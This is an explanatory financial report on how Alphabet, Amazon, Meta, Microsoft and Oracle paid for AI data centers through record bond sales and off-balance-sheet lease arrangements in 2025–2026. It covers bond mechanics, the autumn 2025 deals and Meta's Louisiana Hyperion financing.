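# Big Tech's record bond borrowing for AI data centers, June 2026

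## How companies borrow by selling bonds, and how Big Tech paid for data centers before 2025

By early June 2026, five American technology companies, Alphabet (the parent of Google), Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, had sold $159 billion of bonds since January, according to the financial data firm Dealogic. Duprey's *In 5 Months, Big Tech Has Borrowed More Than In the Last 5 Years* (2026) compares that with roughly $150 billion for all of 2020 to 2024. The companies had said they would have spent about $750 billion on AI data centers by the end of the year, according to Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026). They did not all rely on bonds to the same degree. In 2025 the cost of AI had pushed all of them except Microsoft to the bond market, according to Goldfarb's *Wall Street Is Rushing to Fund the AI Bonanza* (2026).

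The industry calls these companies hyperscalers because they run very large cloud data centers, buildings full of computers that they use themselves or rent out. For years they paid for those buildings mostly from their own earnings.

### Bonds, yields and ratings

A bond is a loan that a company takes from many investors at once, in pieces that the investors can later sell to each other. The company promises to pay regular interest, called the coupon, and to return the sum it borrowed, called the face value, on a set date. Bondholders own no part of the company and get nothing extra if it does well, but they have a stronger claim than shareholders. *What Are Corporate Bonds?*, a guide from the SEC, the US markets regulator, explains that a company has a legal duty to pay its bondholders but no similar duty to pay dividends, and that bondholders come ahead of shareholders in a bankruptcy.

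The coupon on an ordinary bond stays fixed while its market price changes, so investors compare bonds by yield, the yearly return at today's price. The SEC gives the example of a 10-year bond with a face value of $1,000 and a 4% coupon. Someone who buys it for $1,000 earns 4.00% a year. Someone who pays $900 receives the same $40 a year and, at the end, gets back $100 more than they paid, for a yield of 5.31%. At a price of $1,100, the yield is only 2.84%. Price and yield therefore move in opposite directions. When new bonds start to pay more, the prices of older bonds fall because investors won't pay full price for a lower coupon.

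Companies have to offer higher yields than the US government because investors consider the government almost certain to pay. The spread is the difference between the yield on a company's bond and the yield on a government bond of the same length. Traders quote it in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point, so a spread of 118 basis points means an extra 1.18 percentage points a year. Spreads widen when investors grow warier of a company, and can also widen when it sells more bonds than its usual buyers want. *Big 5 AI 'hyperscalers' have quadrupled their use of debt* (Edwards, 2025) reports that Yuri Seliger, an analyst at Bank of America, blamed the large supply of new bonds for a rise in the hyperscalers' spreads that autumn.

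Rating agencies publish opinions on how likely a borrower is to pay its debts, and the borrower usually pays the agency a fee. S&P Global Ratings, one of the largest, grades from AAA down to D. Bonds rated BBB- or above are investment grade, and those rated BB+ or below are high yield, or "junk". According to the SEC's *What Are High-yield Corporate Bonds?*, sellers of high-yield bonds include heavily indebted companies and young companies without a track record. In S&P's historical statistics, 0.91% of companies rated BBB defaulted within three years, compared with 4.17% at BB and 12.41% at B. Some investors set a minimum rating for anything they buy, according to *Conflicts of interest and associated conduct risks* (2020), a report by IOSCO, the international association of securities regulators. A company that drops below investment grade can lose lenders and have to pay more to those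 that remain.

Duration measures how much a bond's price falls when yields rise. As a rule of thumb, a bond with a duration of 10 loses about 10% of its price if interest rates rise by one percentage point, according to *Brush Up on Bonds* from FINRA, the body that oversees US brokers. Longer bonds have higher durations. A 30-year bond with a 6.18% coupon, selling at face value, has a duration of about 13.6. A 5-year bond with the same coupon has a duration of about 4.2, so the same rise in yields lowers the 30-year bond's price by about three times as much. Insurance companies still want long bonds because their promises to customers can run for decades.

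Owners of data centers have a reason to sell long-term bonds. Buildings, land and power connections can last 20 to 30 years, as BNN Bloomberg (2026) points out, and a long-term bond with a fixed coupon locks in the cost of financing them. But AI chips may need replacing every few years, and they are part of the largest expense. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026) gives a rule of thumb that computers and other IT equipment account for about three quarters of spending on a new data center, and the building for one quarter. A company that paid for a whole data center with 30-year bonds would still owe money for its first chips long after it had scrapped them.

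### Why index funds buy large new bonds

A bond index is a list of bonds that meet published rules, such as all investment-grade dollar bonds above a certain size. Most indexes weight each borrower by the amount of its debt, so a company that borrows more takes up a larger share of the index.

If a company whose bonds make up $20 billion of a $1 trillion index sells another $10 billion, its share of the index rises from 2% to just under 3% ($30 billion of $1,010 billion). A $50 billion fund that has promised to match the index must then raise its holding from $1 billion to almost $1.5 billion, whatever its managers think of the price. If no new money has come in, the fund sells a little of everything else to pay for the purchase. Managers who choose their own bonds feel some of the same pressure, because clients compare their results with the index.

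Alphabet and Amazon sold large amounts of bonds in Europe in 2026. US companies' share of one index of euro corporate bonds rose from 19.58% at the start of the year to 20.12%, according to Morningstar's *How Amazon and Alphabet Are Borrowing Billions in Europe for AI*.

This automatic demand is limited to roughly the share of the market that trackers own. The fund in the example owns about 5% of the index and takes about 5% of the new bond. Unless trackers own most of the market, the seller still has to set a price that attracts investors who can choose not to buy.

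### A bond sale, step by step

A company that sells bonds for the first time may spend a week or two presenting itself to investors. A frequent seller already has a general prospectus on file with the regulator, and it can usually finish a sale in a day.

In the morning, the company's banks announce the sale and publish a first price, called initial price talk. This is a spread over a benchmark such as government bonds for investment-grade bonds, and a yield for high-yield bonds, as de Quinsonas explains in *Is Initial Price Talk a genuine price discovery tool?* The banks deliberately set the first spread or yield high to attract investors. Over the next few hours, investors send in orders stating how much they would buy and at what spread, and the banks collect these in an order book. If enough orders arrive, the banks lower, or "tighten", the spread, and some investors drop out because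 the yield is lower. The banks and the company then fix the final spread and the amount, which is sometimes larger than first planned, and divide the bonds among the remaining investors. They may favor investors likely to keep the bonds. According to IOSCO, banks rarely leave the book open overnight, because the market could move against the sale.

For *Demand Elasticity in the Primary Market for Corporate Bonds*, Hotchkiss, Wang and Zhao (2026) collected order-book data on 2,955 investment-grade dollar bonds from October 2019 to December 2023. On average, the banks opened at a spread of 159 basis points and finished at 134, while orders peaked at $3.4 billion and fell to $2.8 billion as the spread came down.

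Two numbers sum up how a sale went. The cover ratio is investors' orders divided by the amount sold; in this sample, it averaged 4.4 at the peak of the order book. The new-issue concession is the extra yield a company offers on a new bond compared with its existing ones. Buyers expect this extra yield because they have to set up a new bond in their systems before they can hold it. IB Interview Questions, a training site for would-be bankers, puts the usual concession for investment-grade companies at 5 to 15 basis points.

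Suppose a company sells $10 billion of 30-year bonds at a final spread of 118 basis points, on a day when the government's 30-year bonds yield 5.00%. The company pays 6.18%, or $618 million a year. The government would pay $500 million on the same sum, and the spread adds the other $118 million. If the company's existing 30-year bonds trade at a spread of 106 basis points, the concession is 12 basis points, which adds $12 million to the yearly bill, or $360 million over the life of the bond. If the banks opened at a spread of 143 basis points, tightening saves the company $25 million a year. If investors ordered $34 billion of the bonds, the cover ratio is 3.4.

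A high cover ratio often reflects investor enthusiasm, but it is hard to interpret without the concession, because banks can always attract more orders by offering more yield. The ratio also depends on whether it is measured at the peak of the order book or at the end. Hotchkiss and colleagues found that cover ratios were exceptionally high during the COVID-19 crisis, when companies were selling their bonds too cheaply. They argue that in a nervous market a few canceled orders can push the price down a long way, so banks build up a bigger cushion of orders first, and the borrower pays for it.

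In the same data, larger bonds attracted proportionally fewer new orders for each extra basis point than smaller ones did. The average bond was $859 million, and the sample ends before the AI borrowing began, so it is only limited evidence of what happens when one company wants to borrow $10 billion or $30 billion in a day. Companies reduce the problem by splitting a big sale into several maturities. When Oracle set out to raise about $18 billion in September 2025, it offered the bonds in six parts, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Tech companies tap debt markets to fund AI and cloud expansion* (2026).

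### Operating cash flow, capital spending and free cash flow

Whether a company needs to borrow depends on its cash, and profit can be a poor guide to that. Operating cash flow is the money a company receives from customers minus what it pays for staff, suppliers, electricity and taxes. Capital spending, or capex, is money spent on long-lasting assets, such as buildings, chips and power equipment. Free cash flow is operating cash flow minus capital spending.

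In this invented example, a company's business brings in the same amount in each of three years, and the amount it pays shareholders through dividends and buybacks (purchases of its own shares) also stays the same.

| $ billion | Modest building | More building | Heavy building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cash flow | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Capital spending | 40 | 70 | 110 |
| Free cash flow | 60 | 30 | −10 |
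| Dividends and buybacks | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Left over, or to be found | 15 | −15 | −55 |

With modest building, the company adds $15 billion to its savings. With heavy building, free cash flow is negative, and the company has to draw on savings, borrow, sell new shares or pay its shareholders less. The shortfall in the middle column is easier to overlook because free cash flow is still positive, but the company has promised its shareholders $15 billion more than it has left.

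The company might report a good profit in all three years, because accountants spread the cost of a chip or a building over the years the company expects to use it. Spending $110 billion lowers the first year's profit by only a fraction of that, but the cash is gone as soon as the company pays its suppliers.

### How the five companies paid for data centers up to 2024

Until 2024, big American technology companies were among the lightest borrowers in the investment-grade market, and their operating cash flows comfortably covered both capital spending and payments to shareholders (Eufinger and Sakasai, 2026, *An AI debt wave meets uneven balance-sheet risk*). The money came from advertising at Alphabet and Meta, from cloud computing and retail at Amazon, and from software and cloud computing at Microsoft. These four also held large amounts of cash. Aldasoro and colleagues, writing for the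 Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, found that the five companies had historically carried substantially less debt relative to total assets than other US companies outside finance.

The five companies did sell some bonds, together averaging $28 billion a year by a Bank of America count that Edwards reports. Gillum's *AI's New Frontier* uses the same average for 2020 to 2024. Five years at that rate make $140 billion, close to Duprey's $150 billion. In 2024 the companies sold less than the average, $17 billion according to Dealogic data cited by Goldfarb, or $20 billion according to Eufinger and Sakasai. Axios' *Google and Big Tech are on a borrowing spree* (2026) reports that Amazon's sale in November 2025 was its first in three years. The five sold $45 billion of bonds in the United States in less than the first two months of 2026, more than in any full year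 since 2011 except 2025, according to PitchBook data in Axios' *Big Tech bets big on bonds*.

Even these modest totals overstate how much new money the companies borrowed. Bond sale totals are normally gross, so a company that sells $5 billion of bonds to repay $5 billion of old ones adds $5 billion to the total while its debt stays the same. Companies also sell bonds to buy back shares or take over other companies, and none of the yearly totals shows separately how much went into data centers.

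Alphabet and Amazon likewise paid for most of the first stage of the AI build-out with cash from their older businesses, Goldfarb writes, until the expense drove every hyperscaler except Microsoft to the bond market in 2025. At the start of that year, analysts expected the hyperscalers' capital spending in 2026 to reach $296 billion, according to Eufinger and Sakasai. By mid-May 2026, that forecast had more than doubled.

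A company in that position could sell new shares instead of bonds. Aldasoro and colleagues give several reasons against it: AI companies' share prices swing widely, large sales are possible only for short periods, and each new share reduces existing owners' stake in the company. Debt also costs roughly half as much as equity, Neil Sun, a portfolio manager at RBC Global Asset Management, told Quartz. A company with little debt and a high credit rating can keep borrowing for a long time before lenders start to worry.

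Oracle had much less of that room. The software company set out to become a cloud company and rent computing power to AI developers such as OpenAI, but it had less cash coming in than the other hyperscalers to pay for its plans. Its credit rating is also lower, though still investment grade, while most of the others are rated in the A to AA range. Averages for the group hide these differences. Aldasoro and colleagues weight their comparison by total assets, and Oracle has the fewest of the five, so its debts barely affect the result.

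Oracle had also been a fairly minor seller of long-term bonds until the build-out, according to BNN Bloomberg. By May 2026, after several months of heavy borrowing, it had $123.5 billion of debt, more than three times its $38.5 billion of cash.

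## September to December 2025: the first large bond sales for AI

The five companies sold $109 billion of bonds in 2025, about $90 billion of it in the last four months of the year, according to Eufinger and Sakasai. Nearly all of the autumn borrowing came from four of them. Oracle sold first, on September 24. Meta followed on October 30, Alphabet on November 3 and Amazon on November 17, while Microsoft stayed out of the market.

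### Oracle and Meta

Oracle needed the money most, because its cloud contracts with customers such as OpenAI and Meta required large upfront spending. Its free cash flow had turned negative in 2025 for the first time since 1992, and analysts expected it to stay negative until 2029, according to Treasury & Risk's *Oracle Raises $18 Billion in Second Biggest Bond Sale This Year* (2025).

Oracle sold $18 billion of bonds in six parts, with maturities from 5 to 40 years. Its *Final Pricing Term Sheet* (2025), filed with the SEC that day, shows spreads rising from 75 basis points on the 5-year bond to 137 on the 40-year. The banks had initially marketed the 40-year bond at a spread of about 165 basis points. Orders peaked at nearly $88 billion. Annual interest on the bonds totals about $963 million.

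Oracle got these terms with ratings of Baa2 from Moody's and BBB from S&P, one step above the lowest investment-grade rating. Both agencies had a negative outlook on the company, meaning they might lower its rating, and a downgrade followed in 2026. Robert Schiffman, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, told Treasury & Risk that lenders were confident because Oracle already had signed contracts for what it was building. However, the value of those contracts depended on the customers' ability to pay, and OpenAI was one of the main customers.

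Meta was in a much stronger position. At the end of September it had $44.4 billion in cash and securities it could easily sell, against $28.8 billion of debt, according to Meta's *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025). On that October 29 call, Meta said it would spend $70 billion to $72 billion on capital projects in 2025, and that the increase in 2026 would be "notably larger". The next day its shares fell as much as 14%, and it sold $30 billion of bonds, more than doubling its debt. Investors ordered about $125 billion of the bonds, breaking the record of $120 billion set by a sale by the pharmacy company CVS Health in 2018, according to Bloomberg's *Meta’s Jumbo Bond Sale Draws Record $125 Billion of Orders* (2025).

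Shareholders and bondholders were reacting to different risks. Shareholders lose if Meta spends tens of billions on data centers that earn too little, while bondholders receive the same interest as long as Meta can pay it. A year's interest on the new bonds is about $1.54 billion, and Meta's operations had brought in that much cash roughly every five days in the previous quarter, for a total of $30 billion. A one-time, non-cash tax charge of $15.9 billion may also have contributed to the fall in the shares, according to Treasury & Risk's *Meta Defies AI Spending Gloom with Bond Sale* (2025).

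Meta's *Pricing Term Sheet* (2025) lists six parts, again maturing in 5 to 40 years, at spreads of 50 to 110 basis points. The 30-year bond was priced at a spread of 98. PitchBook's *Meta completes $30B bond deal amid AI investment surge* reports that a similar Meta bond, due in 2054, was trading at a spread of 94 after widening by 10 basis points in a day. Despite record orders, Meta therefore paid a new-issue concession of about 4 basis points over the latest spread, or about 14 over the spread a day earlier.

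### Alphabet and Amazon

Alphabet sold $17.5 billion of dollar bonds in eight parts, with maturities from 3 to 50 years, and €6.5 billion (about $7.5 billion) of euro bonds in six parts, with maturities from 3 to 39 years. The dollar bonds drew about $90 billion of orders, and the banks lowered the spread on the 50-year bond from about 135 basis points to 107, according to Treasury & Risk's *Alphabet Sells $25 Billion in Corporate Bonds* (2025). Oracle had paid about the same spread to borrow for 10 years.

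Amazon sought about $12 billion and raised $15 billion, in six parts from 3 to 40 years. Amazon's *Final Term Sheet* (2025) lists spreads of 30 to 85 basis points. These were the lowest of the three companies that sold 40-year bonds. Investors initially ordered about $80 billion but withdrew about half of that as the banks lowered the spreads, according to sources cited by Hoffman and Laniyan in *US IG Wrap*, a market report from the data firm 9fin. That would leave about $40 billion in orders and reduce the cover ratio from 5.3 to 2.7.

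| Dollar bond sale | Amount ($ billion) | Maturities (years) | Spread, shortest to longest (basis points) | Highest reported orders ($ billion) | Cover ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle, September 24 | 18 | 5 to 40 | 75 to 137 | 88 | 4.9 |
| Meta, October 30 | 30 | 5 to 40 | 50 to 110 | 125 | 4.2 |
| Alphabet, November 3 | 17.5 | 3 to 50 | 107 on the longest | 90 | 5.1 |
| Amazon, November 17 | 15 | 3 to 40 | 30 to 85 | 80 | 5.3 |

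These cover ratios are close to the average of 4.4 that Hotchkiss and colleagues found for much smaller bonds in earlier years. Meta's record order book looks less exceptional by this measure because the company was selling so many bonds.

None of the four companies committed to spending the money on AI. Oracle could use it for capital spending, acquisitions or debt repayment, among other things. Alphabet said the money was for "general corporate purposes", possibly including debt repayment, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Alphabet in $17.5 Billion Offering and €6.5 Billion Offering* (2025). Amazon's *Preliminary Prospectus Supplement* (2025) lists uses ranging from capital spending to share buybacks. Meta told investors that it was arranging long-term funding for its AI data centers, according to The DESK's *Origination*, while PitchBook reports that it did not assign the money to a specific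 purpose. These reports are compatible, since a company can describe its plans to investors without writing them into a bond's terms. It is still fairly safe to link the bonds to AI, because data centers were what had changed in these companies' budgets.

### Why companies with large cash holdings borrowed

The companies' spending was growing faster than the cash coming in. Aldasoro and colleagues, in their bulletin for the Bank for International Settlements, found that capital spending by the five had risen both in dollars and as a share of revenue, and that free cash flow had fallen below capital spending. That happens as soon as a company invests more than half of its operating cash flow, so it is not quite a shortage of cash.

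Meta's operations brought in $30 billion in the third quarter of 2025. It spent $19.4 billion of that on capital projects and $4.5 billion on dividends and share buybacks, which left $6.1 billion. Meta could therefore have paid for that quarter's data centers without borrowing, and its bond sale makes more sense as preparation for spending in 2026 and later. Analysts also expected Amazon's capital spending to pass $147 billion in 2026, about three times its 2023 level, according to Transport Topics' *Amazon Attracts About $80 Billion of Orders for US Bond Sale*.

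Borrowing early also let the companies keep cash in reserve. Meta's $44.4 billion would have covered only seven or eight months of capital spending at the 2025 rate. Susan Li, its finance chief, said on the October call that the company wanted "maximum long-term flexibility" and that its strong finances allowed it to invest while also drawing on outside capital. Such a reserve is cheap for a company that lenders trust. If Meta had put the $4 billion from its 5-year bond into 5-year government bonds, it would have lost roughly the 50-basis-point spread, or $20 million a year.

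In September 2025 the average spread over government bonds for investment-grade companies reached its lowest level in nearly three decades, and one trader said that new-issue concessions were "absent", according to Treasury & Risk's *US Corporate Bond Sales Surge as Borrowing Costs Keep Falling* (2025). By late October, investors had put money into short- and medium-term investment-grade bond funds for 25 weeks in a row. Most companies were selling bonds to replace old ones, which left funds with more cash than new debt to buy. Meta paid a spread of 110 basis points for 40 years, compared with 130 in August 2024, when it borrowed only about a third as much. Its coupon was still higher, at 5.75% instead of 5.55%, because government bond yields had risen.

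Debt also has a tax advantage. US companies can deduct interest from their taxable profits, within limits, but not dividends. At the federal rate of 21%, deducting all the interest on Meta's new bonds would save the company about $324 million a year. But the deduction already existed when these companies borrowed little, so it cannot explain why their borrowing rose in the autumn of 2025.

Aldasoro and colleagues also give the long life of data centers as a reason to borrow. Of the $80.5 billion in dollar bonds that the four companies sold, about 46% had maturities of 20 years or more, and about a third had maturities of roughly 7 years or less. Most of the cost is for shorter-lived equipment, so the bonds' maturities match the life of the assets loosely at best. Long bonds also save the borrower from having to find new lenders every few years while it is still building.

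Of these reasons, growing spending best explains why companies with so much cash borrowed at all, and low spreads help explain why they borrowed in such a rush.

The bulletin's figures on the move from cash to debt mostly cover private credit, which is lending that investment funds negotiate directly with borrowers. Outstanding private credit to AI-related companies had grown from almost nothing to more than $200 billion, and from less than 1% of all private credit to almost 8%. The average loan was $169 million, so most of these borrowers were far smaller than the hyperscalers. The bond sale totals are stronger evidence that the five hyperscalers' own funding had changed.

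These private loans carried an average spread of 6.2 percentage points, compared with 6.1 for loans to other companies. Aldasoro and colleagues contrast this with the high share prices of AI companies, and conclude that either lenders were underestimating the risks or shareholders were overestimating future profits. A third possibility is that lenders, who do not share in the profits, see an ordinary risk of default in a company whose shareholders hope for enormous gains. Meta's shares plunged on the day of its bond sale, which showed that lenders and shareholders can judge the same company very differently.

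### Morgan Stanley's $1.5 trillion financing gap

Morgan Stanley published *Bridging a $1.5tr Data Center Financing Gap* (2025) on July 16, ten weeks before Oracle's sale. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *Financing the Data Center Boom*, Morgan Stanley forecast $2.9 trillion of spending on data centers worldwide through 2028, including hardware, real estate and power. The bank expected the hyperscalers to cover $1.4 trillion from their own cash flows, leaving $1.5 trillion to come from outside financing.

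The bank then divided the gap among possible sources of money. Aigazine's *Data Center Private Credit Set to Dominate Funding* lists $800 billion from private credit, $350 billion from private equity and sovereign funds, $200 billion from corporate debt and $150 billion from asset-backed securities, which are bonds that pay investors from the income of particular assets.

Because the gap is the difference between two large forecasts, a small error in either one changes it a lot. If spending turned out 10% higher and the hyperscalers' contribution stayed the same, the gap would grow by $290 billion, or almost a fifth. Morgan Stanley also expected a "manageable" amount of corporate bonds, and allowed only $200 billion for corporate debt through 2028. Between September 2025 and mid-May 2026, the five companies sold about $240 billion of bonds, according to Eufinger and Sakasai. Not all of that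 money went into data centers, but the bank almost certainly underestimated how much the companies would borrow in their own names.

### Wider spreads and the cost of insuring Oracle's debt

By November, lenders were demanding higher returns. Between September 1 and November 14, spreads widened by 48 basis points on Oracle's bonds, 15 on Meta's and 10 on Alphabet's, according to Bank of America research reported by Edwards. These increases of 27% to 49% were much larger than the increase across the investment-grade market. The analyst Yuri Seliger, who blamed the widening on the supply of new bonds, counted $121 billion of borrowing by the five companies so far that year. His total included $27 billion for a Meta data center in Louisiana that is missing from some other counts.

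Supply cannot fully explain the wider spreads, because Meta sold far more bonds than Oracle that autumn, yet its spread widened by less than a third as much. Investors seem to have worried about Oracle in particular. The spread on Oracle's new 30-year bond had widened from 125 basis points to 158 by October 30, according to PitchBook, which also mentions thin profit margins in the company's AI cloud business. Government bond yields fell over the same five weeks, which limited the loss, but Oracle's bond still lost roughly 3% of its price, or about $100 million on the $3.5 billion sold.

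In January 2026 an Ohio carpenters' pension fund that had bought some of the bonds sued Oracle, claiming that the company had not told investors in September how much more debt it would need, according to Bloomberg's *Oracle Is Sued Over Disclosures Tied to 2025 Bond Offering* (2026). Within weeks of the sale, banks had begun to arrange another $38 billion of debt for data centers tied to Oracle. But on the day of the bond sale, Treasury & Risk had already reported an estimate by the research firm CreditSights that Oracle would need to issue around $65 billion of debt through 2028.

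Investors could also protect themselves with credit default swaps, in which the buyer pays a yearly fee and the seller covers the loss if a company fails to repay its debt. At a price of 100 basis points, protection on $10 million of debt costs $100,000 a year. The price of protection on Oracle's debt jumped on the day of its September bond sale to the highest level since May 7, and investors were still buying protection in early November. The price can rise because investors think default is more likely, or because more lenders want protection at the same time. Both may have applied to Oracle, whose lenders suddenly had much more money at stake.

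The strain was mild for the stronger companies. Hoffman and Laniyan found that Amazon's spreads barely moved in the week after its sale, and new bonds across the market still drew about three times as many orders as the companies needed. But with a week of November left, investment-grade companies had already sold $133 billion of bonds, a record for the month, and investors told the two reporters that the speed had surprised them. One explained that such strong companies did not sound out the banks before announcing a sale. Seliger expected the hyperscalers to sell another $100 billion of bonds in 2026, a figure they passed before the middle of May.

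## Data center debt kept off the companies' balance sheets since October 2025

Nine days before selling $30 billion of its own bonds, Meta announced a deal in which another company was borrowing $27.3 billion to build it a data center. Counts of the companies' own bonds exclude that sum because Meta was not the borrower, and Meta does not list it as debt in its accounts. But the lenders are relying on Meta for nearly all of their repayment.

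The five companies have made many such commitments, mostly by agreeing to rent buildings that someone else pays to construct. A company that promises 20 years of rent has taken on fixed payments much like those on a bond, but bond totals don't include them. Microsoft is the extreme case, having sold no bonds in 2026 until the end of October. By midyear, it had signed more leases on data centers it had not yet moved into than any of the other four.

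### Meta's data center in Louisiana

The data center campus, Hyperion, is in Richland Parish, Louisiana, and has a planned capacity of just over 2 gigawatts, according to S&P Global Ratings' *Understanding Our 'A+' Rating For Meta & Blue Owl Data Center Megaproject*. Meta (2025) announced on October 21 that it would own 20% of the joint venture behind the campus, and that funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital would own 80%. The partners agreed to cover about $27 billion of development costs in the same proportions, for the buildings and long-lived power, cooling and network equipment. Meta contributed the land and the construction already under way, Blue Owl's funds put in about $7 billion in cash, and the venture paid Meta about $3 billion.

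The borrower is Beignet Investor LLC, a special purpose vehicle, which is a separate company set up to own one project and borrow against it. Lenders to such a vehicle have a claim on the project, and can pursue the other companies involved only to the extent of any guarantees those companies have signed. Accounts of the ownership differ slightly. The pseudonymous investment writer findvalue23 writes in *Study* that Meta owns 20% of Beignet and Blue Owl's funds own 80%, and that Beignet owns another company, Laidley, which will own the campus. Meta's announcement describes the debt as part of the capital that Blue Owl raised. Another pseudonymous writer, highyieldharry, suggests in *Credit's role in the AI Buildout* thinking of Blue Owl as the borrower and Meta as the tenant, which is probably the easiest way to understand the arrangement.

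PIMCO, one of the largest bond managers, and a few other investors bought the debt in a private sale run by Morgan Stanley. The debt has a coupon of 6.58%, or about $1.8 billion a year, and S&P rated it A+, one notch below Meta itself. Meta's own 40-year bonds, sold nine days after the announcement, had a coupon of 5.75%. On $27.3 billion, the difference is about $227 million a year, which the vehicle has to recover from the rent. This is a rough measure of what Meta pays to keep the debt off its books, though some of the difference reflects construction risk and the difficulty of reselling a private bond. The lenders seem to have got a good deal, since the debt soon traded at 110% of its face value, according to highyieldharry.

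Meta starts paying rent on June 1, 2029. The leases run for four years, and Meta can renew them for up to 20 years in total. Meta reported rent of $12.3 billion for the first four years, or about $3.1 billion a year, in filings quoted in Moody's *Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk* (2026). Repaying $27.3 billion in equal yearly installments over 20 years at 6.58% would take about $2.5 billion a year, so the rent would cover the payments if Meta stayed for the full 20 years at a similar rent. If Meta left after four years, the vehicle would still owe about $24 billion on that schedule.

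Lenders would not normally accept a four-year lease with optional renewals. The law firm Clifford Chance, which advised on the Louisiana financing, says in its briefing *The Data Center Lease is the Bond* (2026) that rating agencies give little or no value to renewals the tenant can refuse. A common lease runs for 15 years before any renewal, and the developer borrows only what 15 years of rent can support. Meta got its four-year lease by offering a guarantee to make up for the shorter term. Bloomberg Law's *Meta's Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025) reported in September that this guarantee had set off a bidding war among lenders.

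### What Meta owes if it leaves

Some of Meta's promises apply before the campus opens. If construction runs late, Meta must still pay the full rent and recovers the money gradually through credits, according to findvalue23. Meta also covers any costs above 105% of the budget, so the venture must cover roughly the first $1.35 billion of an overrun.

The main promise is a residual value guarantee, in which a tenant guarantees that a building will be worth at least a certain amount when the tenant leaves. For Hyperion, that amount starts at about $28 billion and falls over time. If Meta ends a lease or doesn't renew it, and the campus is worth less than the guaranteed amount, Meta pays the difference in cash, subject to some other conditions.

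Suppose Meta leaves in 2033, when the guaranteed amount has fallen to $25 billion (an invented figure) and the vehicle still owes $24 billion.

| $ billion | Campus keeps its value | Campus loses value | Campus is nearly worthless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the campus | 35 | 15 | 5 |
| Meta's payment | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Total available | 35 | 25 | 25 |
| Owed to lenders | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Left for the owners | 11 | 1 | 1 |

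Meta bears the fall in value. Blue Owl's funds lose most of what they hoped to earn, because they share only what is left after the lenders are paid. The lenders get all their money back unless Meta cannot pay or the conditions of the guarantee are not met. The guarantee covers the first 16 years of operation, up to the last of the four renewal dates. If Meta renews then, it owes rent for the final four years. The lenders can therefore rely at nearly every point on either rent that Meta has already promised or the guarantee. S&P's analysts considered the project itself fairly risky, according to The Information, but gave it a high rating because of Meta's backing.

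Meta put its maximum possible loss on the venture at $45.95 billion at the end of 2025, according to the research firm Hudson Labs. This includes the first four years of rent, the full guaranteed amount, Meta's $1.83 billion investment and the money it still expects to put in. Meta would lose that much only if the campus became worthless, which is very unlikely.

### Why the debt does not appear in Meta's accounts

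A company normally includes in its own accounts the assets and debts of every company it controls. Ownership shares are a poor guide to who controls a special purpose vehicle, because contracts settle most of the important decisions in advance. US accounting rules class many such vehicles as "variable interest entities". The "primary beneficiary" of such a vehicle is a company that directs the activities that most affect the vehicle's results and could also bear significant losses or receive significant gains. That company must consolidate the vehicle, meaning it counts the vehicle's debt as its own.

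Meta decided it was not the primary beneficiary, according to Wallstreetcn's *$27 billion data center project not consolidated! Ernst & Young issues warning* (2026). A possible loss of $46 billion is hard to call insignificant, so Meta's conclusion has to rest on someone else directing the activities that matter most. That is debatable, since Meta manages the construction and the property and will be the only tenant. Its auditor, EY, found the question "especially challenging" and listed it as a critical audit matter, according to IFR's *Moody's opinion threatens to derail off-balance-sheet data centre deals* (2026). Auditors use that label for the hardest judgments in a set of accounts, not for objections, and EY approved Meta's accounts. A columnist in IFR's *Hyperion irony* (2026) argues that Meta's treatment fits poorly with the risk investors believed they were taking when they bought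 the debt.

A tenant records a lease as a liability on the day it begins, when the landlord makes the building available. Until then the tenant has received nothing, so the promised rent appears only in the notes to the accounts. Meta's leases at Hyperion begin in 2029.

On that day, Meta will calculate its liability by adding up the rent it is committed to and discounting it to present value. At an interest rate of 5%, four years of rent come to about $11 billion. Meta will have to include rent from later terms only if it is "reasonably certain" to renew, which Moody's takes to mean a likelihood above 70%. It will have to include a payment under the guarantee only if that payment is probable, which requires that Meta be likely to leave and that the campus be worth less than the guaranteed amount.

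Moody's points out that the later rent and the guarantee can both stay off Meta's balance sheet. If Meta thinks there is a 60% chance that it will renew the lease, the later rent stays off because 60% is not reasonably certain, and the guarantee stays off because Meta will probably not leave. But Meta must either renew or leave, and either could cost it billions of dollars. At the end of 2025, it recorded no liability for the guarantee.

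Moody's and S&P disagree about how to treat this debt. S&P adds nothing to Meta's debt for the guarantee, because an outside appraisal valued the campus well above the guaranteed amount. It also decided not to consolidate the vehicle because Meta is free to leave, although the site's importance to Meta's business would normally favor consolidation. Moody's may make its own addition to Meta's debt when the accounts understate what the company is likely to pay. David Gonzales, one of the two Moody's analysts behind the February report, told IFR that the accounting did not match the expected economics of the deal.

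### How large the commitments are

Moody's counted $969 billion of future lease payments in the five companies' filings up to the end of 2025, about twice as much as a year earlier. Of this, $307 billion was for leases already under way, which the balance sheets include. The other $662 billion was for leases that had not begun, up from $231 billion. Oracle accounted for $248 billion of that, about twice what it had borrowed, according to *Google, Meta and the AI 'hyperscalers' are on a $1 trillion borrowing* (Gerut, 2026). The five companies had about $420 billion of debt on their balance sheets.

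PIMCO counted $675 billion of leases not yet begun at the end of February 2026, and $822 billion in the next round of quarterly filings. The $147 billion increase is close to the $159 billion of bonds the companies sold between January and early June. PIMCO's figures are comparable with Moody's figure of $662 billion, but not with Moody's figure of $969 billion.

The largest figure comes from the Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report* of November 13, 2026. The Fed counted more than $1 trillion of leases not yet begun and more than $2 trillion of residual value guarantees and take-or-pay contracts (which require a buyer to pay for an agreed amount even if it takes less). Lichtenberg (2026) notes in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* that the Fed included Broadcom and Nvidia as well as the five hyperscalers.

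| Count | Date | Companies | What it includes | $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moody's | End of 2025 | 5 | Leases not yet begun | 662 |
| Moody's | End of 2025 | 5 | All future lease payments | 969 |
| PIMCO | End of February 2026 | Hyperscalers | Leases not yet begun | 675 |
| PIMCO | Later in 2026 | Hyperscalers | Leases not yet begun | 822 |
| Federal Reserve | Mid-2026 | 7 | Leases not yet begun | Over 1,000 |
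| Federal Reserve | Mid-2026 | 7 | Take-or-pay contracts and guarantees | Over 2,000 |

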